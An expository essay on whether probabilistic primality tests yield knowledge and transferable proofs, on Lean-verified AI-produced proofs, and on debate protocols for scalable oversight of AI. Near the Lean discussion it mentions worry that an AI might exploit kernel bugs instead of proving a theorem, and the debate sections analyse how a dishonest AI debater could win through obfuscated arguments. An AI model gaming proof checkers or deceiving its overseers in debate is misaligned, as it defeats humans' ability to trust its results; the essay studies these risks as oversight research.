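Hamami says the probability that n is prime is more than 1 − 4^−k, confusing this with the chance that a composite fails the test. The argument still holds, because it only requires the probability to be high but less than 1.

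### How a base differs from a ticket

Hamami uses an example from Keith DeRose to answer the possible objection that lotteries have winners, whereas a prime has no witnesses at all. A billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number from a hundred million. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, but a ticket holder still does not seem to know that their ticket has lost.

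A more important difference between the lottery and the test is the evidence each provides. A ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket will win or lose, but someone who tests a composite number will almost certainly see it fail. Easwaran and the philosopher Alexander Paseau have both made this point. In this respect the test is more like a newspaper that prints the winning number. People normally say that a reader of the newspaper knows the ticket lost, even though misprints may be more common than winning tickets.

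Hamami replies that the evidence tracks the truth of "n is prime" but not of "b is not a witness". If b were a witness and every base in the test happened to be a liar, the person would still believe that b was not a witness. But this reply takes the test result as given. If b is a witness, then n is composite, and the test would almost certainly have shown this. Before the test, the chance of ending up with a false belief about b was therefore at most 4^−k. If we take the result as given, the evidence does not track "n is prime" either, since the person would believe it whether or not it was true. So the evidence seems to track either both propositions or neither.

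Hamami also finds it absurd that someone could conclude from a test's result that the test was not one of the rare misleading ones. Sherrilyn Roush discusses a similar case, in which somebody left ice cubes outside on a hot day and has not gone back to look. Roush holds that this person knows only that the cubes have very probably melted, and Hamami says the tester likewise knows only that n is very probably prime.

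But the same oddity arises with trial division on a computer. From the verdict that n is prime, the user can deduce that no hardware fault hid a divisor during the run. Like unlucky draws, hardware faults occur at random, and people can estimate how often. If the argument rules out knowledge from random tests, it seems to rule out knowledge from computer calculations too, unless an unlucky draw differs from a hardware fault in some relevant way.

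Hamami draws on two explanations of why lottery ticket holders don't know that their tickets will lose. One, from Sharon Ryan, is that they also have evidence against this belief, because they know that some ticket will or may win. Hamami argues that testers are in the same position, since they know that the test will sometimes accept a composite. But Knuth's estimate for a billion primes suggests that, with random numbers, this may never happen in practice. Mathematicians have much better evidence that some published proofs are wrong, and by Ryan's standard this would count against their knowing any theorem that they have only read in a journal.

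Martin Smith's explanation is more promising. He holds that evidence supports a belief in the right way only if we would need an explanation if the belief were false. If a lottery ticket wins, no explanation is needed. If a composite number passes a random test, Hamami says, the tester was simply unlucky. When a proof fails, by contrast, somebody made a mistake at a particular step, and when a computer fails, something in it malfunctioned. Smith's view therefore separates random tests from proofs and computer calculations, roughly as mathematicians do.

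Even so, few people would put it down to luck if a composite passed forty rounds. They would suspect the random number generator or whoever supplied the number. In 2018, for example, composites fooled cryptographic libraries because researchers had built them to pass. Smith could answer that pure luck remains possible after any number of rounds. The disagreement is then about whether it matters that someone could be wrong through bad luck alone, even when this is far less likely than an ordinary mistake. Fallis had considered whether mathematicians might aim to rule out such errors, and could not see why this should be so important to them.

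### What different accounts of knowledge imply

Reliabilists hold that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. A true belief that n is prime, based on forty random rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, easily qualifies. But so does a true belief that one's lottery ticket will lose, because always believing this is also very reliable. Reliabilists can avoid counting the lottery belief as knowledge by requiring the process to respond to the facts. The Miller–Rabin test meets this requirement, but the policy of always expecting to lose doesn't.

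Other philosophers require that the belief could not easily have been false, a condition called safety. If n is prime, it could not have failed to be prime, so the condition has to be whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about another number. If "easily" means "with a substantial probability", the tester's belief is safe, but so is the ticket holder's. If an error counts as easily possible whenever a different random draw would have produced it, neither belief is safe. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that accounts based on safety generally struggle to exclude lottery beliefs without also excluding clear cases of knowledge by induction.

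One can also accept that people know lottery propositions. Hamami is aware of only two epistemologists who do, Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed. They can grant the first four steps of the argument and reject the fifth, but they have to explain why a person who knows that a ticket will lose should keep it. Someone who instead denies knowledge whenever there is a known chance of error can say that neither lotteries nor random tests give knowledge, but must then say the same of computer proofs.

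Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, surveys the leading accounts of knowledge and finds none that allows mathematical knowledge by deduction while ruling out every other route. Some accounts permit knowledge without proof. Others, such as the theory that a known fact must cause the belief in it, do not apply to mathematics, since numbers do not cause anything. Paseau mentions Marc Lange's 2022 attempt to find a condition that excludes knowledge without proof. Paseau takes lotteries to show only that very strong justification is sometimes not enough for knowledge.

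In a later essay, *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, Paseau names primality testing as a good candidate for knowledge without proof, and reports a referee's suggestion that when mathematicians say something is known, they may mean it is known on the basis of proof. If so, part of the dispute is about what "known" means. Nobody knew on the basis of proof that 2^400 − 593 was prime before 1978, but Rabin may still have known it in the ordinary sense in 1976.

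A middle position is that a passed test justifies belief without giving knowledge. Hamami says that the lottery argument leaves room for this, and elsewhere states that a run of the Miller–Rabin test justifies believing that n is prime. This position is hard to combine with Smith's explanation, because Smith's condition applies to justification as well as knowledge. If an unlucky draw needs no explanation, then on Smith's view the tester is justified in believing only that n is very probably prime, not that it is prime.

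Whether a passed primality test gives knowledge makes no difference to someone choosing a prime for an encryption key, because the risk is the same either way. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the result as a premise. If we know only that n is very probably prime, then every theorem that depends on n being prime needs the same qualification.

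## Judging whether others can rely on the result

Someone who runs a randomized test knows how they chose the bases, but anyone who reads about the test later has to take their word for it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that this is why mathematicians do not count such tests as proofs.

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert will become convinced of the conclusion by considering its steps alone, without trusting the author. The proof can have gaps as long as they don't keep experts from being convinced. The word comes from Michael Rabin, who suggested at a meeting in 2005 that probabilistic proofs are "non-transferable" but didn't clearly explain what this meant. Easwaran grants Fallis's arguments about individual mathematicians and proposes transferability as a goal for the mathematical community. A solitary mathematician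 would have no use for it, but if every published proof is transferable, anyone can check an old one for mistakes, for example after standards of rigour have changed.

### A flawless record for a composite number

Suppose that an author claims that 221 is prime and publishes four rounds of the Miller–Rabin test as evidence. Since 220 = 2^2 × 55, each round starts by raising the base to the 55th power:

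| Base b | b^55 mod 221 | Square of that, mod 221 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 200 | 220 | pass |
| 47 | 174 | 220 | pass |
| 174 | 47 | 220 | pass |
| 200 | 21 | 220 | pass |

Every calculation is correct and every base passes, but 221 = 13 × 17 is composite, and the author has picked the only four liars between 2 and 219. Four random bases from that range would all be liars about once in nine million attempts. Anyone who knows the factors can find the liars without luck. The squares of 5 and 8 are −1 modulo 13, and the squares of 4 and 13 are −1 modulo 17. Each pairing of 5 or 8 modulo 13 with 4 or 13 modulo 17 gives one of the four bases.

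An attentive reader could catch this forgery because the second column contains four different numbers whose square is 220, and no number has more than two square roots modulo a prime. The forger would do better with 79,003 = 199 × 397, which has nearly the maximum share of liars. Halving 79,002 once gives an odd number, so the test involves no further squaring, and a passing base produces only 1 or 79,002. The forger can try about 400 random bases, discard the failures and publish a hundred passes. If those hundred had been the only bases tried, the chance of all of them passing would have been below 10^−60. Readers can easily factor 79,003, but not a similar composite with hundreds of digits.

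Easwaran points out that an author can also fix the bases first and then look for a composite that passes the test for all of them. Either way, the record doesn't show whether the author chose the bases independently of the number, which is the fact that matters. The author could add a sentence saying that they did, but readers would have to trust the author.

### Running the test again

Readers don't have to trust the author, because they can run the test themselves. One random base exposes 221 as composite with a probability of 98%, and ten would miss 79,003 less than once in a million times. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson (2009) concludes that randomized arguments do transfer. He imagines a paper stating that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, "as the reader can verify" by running as many rounds of Miller–Rabin as the reader finds convincing.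 A list of the bases used just records what the author did, like the remark "I first proved Lemma 4 in a different way", and nobody expects readers to be able to confirm such a remark by thinking about it.

Easwaran anticipated this reply. A reader who works through a deductive proof follows the same steps as the author, but a reader who reruns a random test draws different bases and so produces a different proof. Rerunning the test is more like repeating an experiment.

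Jackson answers that readers of ordinary proofs do not all follow the same steps either. If a proof uses the fact that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals. Jackson also objects that if the definition requires readers to be convinced merely by considering what the author wrote, it allows them to use only deduction and so rules out randomized arguments from the start.

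Jackson is right that a reader can accept the claim without trusting the author, but the comparison with gaps in a proof is weaker than it looks. A reader who fills a gap can write down the missing steps, and the next reader can check them without asking where they came from. Rerunning the test leaves the reader, like the author, with a list of bases that nobody else has reason to trust, so every new reader has to rerun it.

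A reader who doubts a reported primality test on a 300-digit number can easily repeat it, since forty rounds take a fraction of a second. Repeating a check that took days is much harder, and the reader can't repeat an interactive proof if the prover is no longer available to answer questions. The record of a zero-knowledge proof gives a reader especially little to rely on, because people who know nothing about the secret can produce equally convincing records.

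### Bases that the author could not have chosen

An author could try to make the record trustworthy by taking the bases from a public source. Easwaran considers the digits of π and a published table of distances between stars. Such a source prevents the author from choosing bases to suit a particular number. But an author who needs only one prime from a large set, for example, could still search the set for a composite that passes the test with the public bases. Easwaran concludes that no fixed list of bases is enough.

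A public source works better if its numbers appear only after the author has announced n. The author could name a future lottery draw or a future output of a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. Naming the draw in advance matters when there are only a few rounds. With five rounds, a bad composite may pass in about one draw in a thousand, so an author who could choose among a year's worth of hourly draws would probably find one that lets it pass. With 64 rounds, the author would gain nothing by choosing. Readers then have to trust the source and the date of the announcement instead of the author.

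In the Fiat–Shamir method, the author computes the bases by hashing n, and readers recompute the hash. Each number has its own list of bases, so an author who wants to cheat has to try one composite after another until one passes. If the hash function behaves like a random source, this would take about 2^128 attempts with 64 rounds, even using composites that have as many liars as the theorem allows. With 15 rounds, about a billion would be enough.

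Easwaran does not discuss lists that depend on n in this way, and they are a problem for both sides. Such a record can convince an expert by its content alone, if the expert accepts the usual conjecture about the hash function. So the criterion does not simply favour deduction, as Jackson suspected it did. But it also doesn't quite match what mathematicians count as proof, because they would presumably still say that nobody had proved n prime. For primality they can avoid the question by running Miller's test, which anyone can repeat exactly.

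### Whether the community should insist

Fallis had already noted in 1998 that proofs allow mathematicians to reach a consensus about what is true, and asked whether probabilistic proofs could do the same. In a 2011 reply to Easwaran, Fallis accepted that the community's goals are essential for understanding which methods mathematicians use, but denied that the goals served by transferability explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely.

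This reply is strong because of the word "completely". Transferability is supposed to let the community check its own work without relying on anyone's testimony. When a test takes little computation and anyone can repeat it, repeating it serves that purpose equally well, and later generations can run as many rounds as they like. The case for refusing a result is much stronger when the result depends on an event that nobody can repeat.

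Easwaran comes close to conceding this. Natural scientists publish experiments that readers cannot verify by thought, and require only that others be able to reproduce them. Mathematicians insist on more, which makes their evidence a little better but may greatly reduce how much they can establish. Easwaran mainly claims that mathematicians do insist on transferability, and the 2009 paper leaves open whether they should.

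*Randomization, Persuasiveness and Rigor in Proofs* (Womack and Farach, 2003) discusses persuasiveness and rigour in connection with randomization. This debate needs care partly because an argument can have one without the other. Every line in the forged record for 79,003 is correct, yet the record should persuade nobody. A reader who has run forty rounds with fresh random bases should be persuaded, although the rounds aren't a deduction.

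### Accepted proofs with mistakes in them

Taken literally, Easwaran's criterion also excludes many ordinary proofs. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, William D'Alessandro calls a proof broken if it contains an error that makes the argument fail as it stands and that a typical expert could not correct immediately. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained several incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians repaired them using methods he had introduced, and he received full credit for the proof. An expert can't become convinced just by considering the steps if some of them are wrong, so the original papers were not transferable.

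D'Alessandro argues that this is normal. In one survey, about half of the journal editors said that referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all of them. Stricter checking would lengthen review, and the median time from submission to acceptance is already more than a year and a half at some leading journals. People also check important proofs further when they later rewrite and use them.

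D'Alessandro therefore divides transferability into two properties. A proof is evaluable if any competent reader could in principle check each of its steps, and impeccable if it contains everything an expert needs to recognize it as correct. Mathematicians require proofs to be evaluable, but instead of impeccability they accept a proof that is right in outline and that experts could repair. This account fits their practice better than Easwaran's. It also preserves the objection to published lists of bases, because a careful enough reader can find any false step in Perelman's papers but cannot tell from a list how somebody chose the number 174.

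This weaker standard still involves trust. A mathematician who accepts a long proof but suspects it contains mistakes is trusting colleagues to be able to fix them. Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell go further and suggest that a proof can transfer to a community instead of a person. Nobody has read the entire classification of the finite simple groups, but each part has convinced somebody competent to judge it.

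### Deduction as a dialogue

In *Deductive proofs*, an M-Phi blog post about Easwaran's paper, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces the distrust of testimony to the origins of deduction. On this account, deductive arguments grew out of debates in ancient Greece between a proponent, who tried to establish a conclusion, and an opponent, who tried to block it. The proponent had to make every step immune to counterexamples, because the opponent would attack any that was not. When people began to write such arguments down, the opponent became part of the method, and an author now answers objections before anyone raises them. Neither side in such a debate has reason to take the other's word for anything, so the proponent cannot support a step by saying "I chose these bases at random."

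This view brings ordinary proofs closer to interactive ones. If the verifier makes no random choices, an interactive proof can be replaced by a written conversation, which has a built-in opponent in almost exactly Dutilh Novaes's sense. When the questions are random, nobody can build the opponent into the text, so an interactive proof still needs the live opponent that written mathematics no longer needs.

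This comparison depends only on how the two kinds of proof work, so an error in the history would not affect it. Easwaran added in a comment on the post that mathematicians learn a great deal of mathematics from testimony alone. Transferability means that they never have to rely on testimony for any particular result.

### A proof that nobody had read

The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is a severe test of all these criteria. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need about 200 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib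 communities declared their full confidence in the proof the day after its release.

They based this on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for judging Lean proofs written by AI:

| Question | Who or what answered it | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what people take it to mean? | Experts who had studied the definitions | Those experts, or the reader's own understanding |
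| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people on their own machines | Their reports, or the reader's own computer |
| Does the code prove that statement and not another? | Two independent comparison programs | That the two programs do not share a fault |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent ones | That no bug is common to all of them |

Computers cannot answer the first question. The library Mathlib already contained the statement of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge wrote the statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which Miller's test depends on. Two of them need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros whose real part is 0, and would be false without it. A slip could also have made a theorem trivial, for instance by restricting it to zeros with a real part above 1, which do not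 exist. A number theorist can rule out such mistakes by reading roughly twenty lines and the definitions behind them, and Rubinstein published an explanation of what each statement means.

A kernel is the small program that decides whether each step of a Lean proof is valid. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people export important proofs and run them through several kernels in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. Such checks became more urgent in 2026, when AI models found a number of kernel bugs and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do this, but that there was no sign it had happened in the apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Breitner has never seen an AI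 agent try it without being asked.

Aaronson also noted that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had. This track record is inductive evidence, and not very strong. A week earlier, Buzzard had warned that, for many of OpenAI's October results, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that would reveal a bad certificate.

The checks on Alpöge's proof were much more thorough. By the end of the first day, two independently written kernels, nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the complete export. Sutherland recorded that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. Breitner's con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound. Software has to check that proof too, so readers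 still have to trust some software.

A failed run in such a log doesn't necessarily mean that the checker rejected the proof. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they couldn't handle one of the constructions in the proof. Sutherland marked these runs as "declined" rather than rejected. A third checker, lean4lean, ran out of steps on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

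### Whether the Lean proof is transferable

In 2009, Easwaran regarded computer proofs as a borderline case. A reader with the code can run the author's program and inspect any part of the reasoning, but still relies on a machine. Mathematicians were hesitant too. After several years of refereeing, the *Annals of Mathematics* accepted only the part of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture that did not depend on computers.

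Everyone who compiled the Lean proof obtained the same exported file, so they all checked the same steps rather than a fresh sample each, as they would with random tests. None of them had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. The proof is evaluable in D'Alessandro's sense, because anyone can pick a step and check whether it follows from earlier ones. But nobody became convinced by considering the steps. Even Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's group version does not fit, because no group of people had read all the parts between them.

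It is most reasonable to regard the proof as transferable to an expert who may use a computer as a tool, as earlier mathematicians used paper. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli remarks that proofs "do not wear their correctness on their sleeve" and that people are fallible when they check them. If an expert's reading counts as considering the steps, even though the expert may overlook something, it would be odd to exclude a check by several programs that is far less likely to miss anything.

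Only the Lean proof gives others grounds to rely on the result. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. In that case, the Lean check does not support the written proof. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it contained only the Lean proof.

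The proof was transferable, but at first few readers could check it themselves. Sutherland's instructions for repeating the full comparison called for about 100 GB of memory, and Jay reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Everyone without such equipment had to rely on testimony, though it came from many people with no stake in the result.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code, but could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, together with a more readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 24 GB of memory. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five statements and that six kernels accept it. Because the rewrite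 was checked separately, readers who trust it need not trust the original 17 million lines.

By Jay's rough conversion, 76,000 lines are fewer than 1,300 pages, which a group of specialists could work through. Before the rewrite, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the zeta function case with help from several AI models. The guide reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proved none of them outright, so its readers still depended on Lean for those.

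A proof that people can read is not necessarily safer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, another expert, had spent months going through it. Some eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Because the whole argument was written out, they could look for mistakes without knowing how Masullo had arrived at it.

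## Overseeing a stronger AI by having two systems argue

Suppose an AI model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses. A lawyer can judge any one of them, but reading every clause of every draft would take too long. Scalable oversight is the problem of checking AI work that the overseer could not do, or could not practically redo. This could be framed as an interactive proof, with the AI as the prover, the lawyer (or a weaker AI model) as the verifier, and "this contract protects the client" as the claim. But the protocols described so far check claims that have an exact mathematical definition, and whether a clause protects a client is a matter of human judgment.

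### Why sum-check fails with a black box

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses contracts as its main example, because a single misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The paper models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that a computation can consult. The computation is a list of instructions, such as "go through the clauses and ask whether the client could accept each one", and every question to a person is a call to the oracle. An oracle can also represent a web search or a sensor reading.

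A proof system relativizes if it still works when the computation being checked consults an arbitrary oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the sum-check protocol shows why. At the end of the protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point. This is easy if the claim is about a logical formula, because arithmetization turns the formula into a polynomial defined at every point, not just at 0 and 1.

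A lawyer's judgment comes with no such formula. Let f(a, b) be 1 if the lawyer would accept the contract and 0 otherwise, where a and b are 1 or 0 depending on whether it includes each of two optional clauses. The simplest polynomial that agrees with all four verdicts has the following value at a = 2 and b = 3:

2f(0, 0) − 3f(0, 1) − 4f(1, 0) + 6f(1, 1).

Changing any one verdict changes the result, so the verifier needs all four. With 30 optional clauses, it would need more than a billion verdicts. The prover could supply the result, but the verifier would have no quick way to check it.

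Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem also fails for computations that consult a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover that argues against the first. Both provers answer the question, then take turns making short statements, and a human verifier decides which one gave the most true and useful information. During training, copies of a model play this zero-sum game against each other, much as AlphaZero learned to play Go. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

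Suppose the question is whether the contract limits the supplier's liability to $1 million. Alice says it does, because clause 40 sets the limit. Bob replies that clause 212 lifts the limit for late deliveries. Alice objects that clause 212 applies only if the buyer has complained in writing, and Bob answers that clause 9 counts every automatic delivery notice as a written complaint. The lawyer now has to read clause 9. If Bob has described it correctly and Alice has no reply, she loses, and she would have done better to answer "no" at the start. She can't switch to another line of argument, because the rules count that as admitting defeat.

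A full review would have to consider every clause that might affect the limit. The debate follows only one path through the possible arguments, but if both sides play well, its outcome is evidence about all the other paths. Debate also relativizes, because the verifier consults the oracle only about the last point in dispute and never needs to represent the oracle as a polynomial.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with a polynomial-time verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE, provided that both sides play perfectly. Any such problem can be reduced to deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Alice chooses the value for each "there is", Bob chooses the value for each "for every", and the verifier evaluates the formula for their choices. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. In an interactive proof with one prover, the verifier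 uses random numbers to catch a lying prover, but in debate it relies on the opponent to do this.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose that Alice claims seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and at least one of the two new numbers must then be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and they continue with that half:

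| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The verifier only has to check the additions and confirm that 3 divides 15. For the primes up to ten billion, Bob would make 34 choices instead of four.

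The verifier also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation carried out by a circuit of logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the number of that gate, its value and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. They also prove that for every problem debate can settle with a polynomial-time verifier, the verifier only needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length.

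These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a liar can win by being more convincing than its opponent. In theory, persuasiveness doesn't matter because the verifier judges the last point correctly, but a person who has just read four confident statements about liability might misjudge it.

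### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but found one they could not fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

For example, let x be the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into a lower and an upper range, equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that neither contains one. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and quickly learns that x is composite, so one of her two claims must be false. To find out which, he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and no published method can factor a number this large. If Alice keeps dividing whichever range he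 picks in this way, and he guesses each time, he has almost no chance of reaching the factor.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can produce this argument without much work. If x really were prime, an honest Alice could make exactly the same argument, and Bob would also fail to find an error in it. A verifier who sides with Alice whenever Bob cannot locate an error will therefore accept false claims. One who sides with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere will reject true ones. (Here the verifier could run Miller–Rabin too, but most questions have no such test.)

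Debaters with unlimited computing power would not have this problem, because Bob could factor x. The theorem about PSPACE is correct, but it assumes such debaters, so it doesn't show that debate would work between real AI systems.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument:

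1. Alice writes down every step of the work, including the answer she expects people to give to each question of judgment.
2. Bob goes through the steps and names one that is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step and nothing else.

Each step depends on a few earlier steps or on one human judgment, so Bob can check them one by one in about the time Alice took to write them. Alice can no longer use the obfuscated argument about x, because she would have to write out roughly 2^1024 divisions.

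The protocol lets the verifier cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate with each other. If the debater is a language model, deleting the earlier messages before asking a question is enough to create such a copy. Cross-examination makes it harder, for example, for a debater to choose the meaning of an ambiguous word only after seeing the opponent's reply.

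Suppose the work takes T steps and people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side then always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the verifier asks people a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The theorem also covers the case in which the AI proposes the solution, as long as people could in principle verify it by going through the full argument. In the theorem, the debaters also put questions to people, but in practice they would predict the answers, so only the verifier's questions take up human time.

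People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would call the flaw clear. If Bob disputes this estimate, the verifier asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the flaw clear is close enough to three quarters.

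Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute then grows as K². It still does not depend on T, but with the constants in the published protocol, a single dispute takes about 20 million answers when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version in Lean with different constants. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of answers grows, not for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

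The guarantee also depends on the human answers being correct. Suppose lawyers would wrongly conclude that one of the 1,000 clauses harms the client. A random spot check would probably miss that clause, but a dishonest Bob who knows about the mistake can point to it and get a sound contract rejected. As with composites chosen to pass a primality test, a low average error rate offers little protection when an adversary picks the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. They also acknowledge that they may overestimate how well the debaters can predict human judgments.

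The biggest restriction is that Alice must be able to write out her whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. For a programmer, the same requirement would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance.

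### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten again. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer expect Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims.
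2. Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She divides that subclaim in turn, and Bob assigns probabilities to the new parts. If these imply a different probability from the one he gave before, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she got it wrong.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the verifier scores Bob's estimate against that verdict.

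Suppose that Alice claims x is prime and divides the search for factors into ten intervals that are equally likely to contain one. Bob knows that one of them contains the smaller factor but not which, so he gives each statement "there is no factor here" a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so whichever interval she picks, the statement about it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she then divides that interval into ten, his estimates for the smaller intervals will be off by about a hundredth. To gain much, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

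Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power and whose estimates Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice's strategy could distinguish his estimates from the truth, that strategy is used to correct them, and the proof shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

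The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts everything a little. Suppose her claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every subclaim a probability of 99%, which is nearly right, but gives her conclusion a probability of zero.

To prevent this, the theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 100 for an argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be right, but 4 for one that rests on a majority vote among many studies, two thirds of which are in favour.

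If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable at every step, then in a debate of d rounds she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes answers the original question wrongly, a well-trained Bob can reduce her average payoff roughly in proportion to how often she does so. This second guarantee holds for unstable arguments too, so Alice gains nothing by making a dishonest argument unstable. She may still lose with an honest argument if it is unstable, because the first guarantee requires stability.

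One wrong step ruins an ordinary mathematical proof, so it is as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest of the argument.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, so the paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

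### Sampling according to sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random and they repeat the process with it. A person judges the last subclaim.

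Bob gives each subclaim a weight and draws subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

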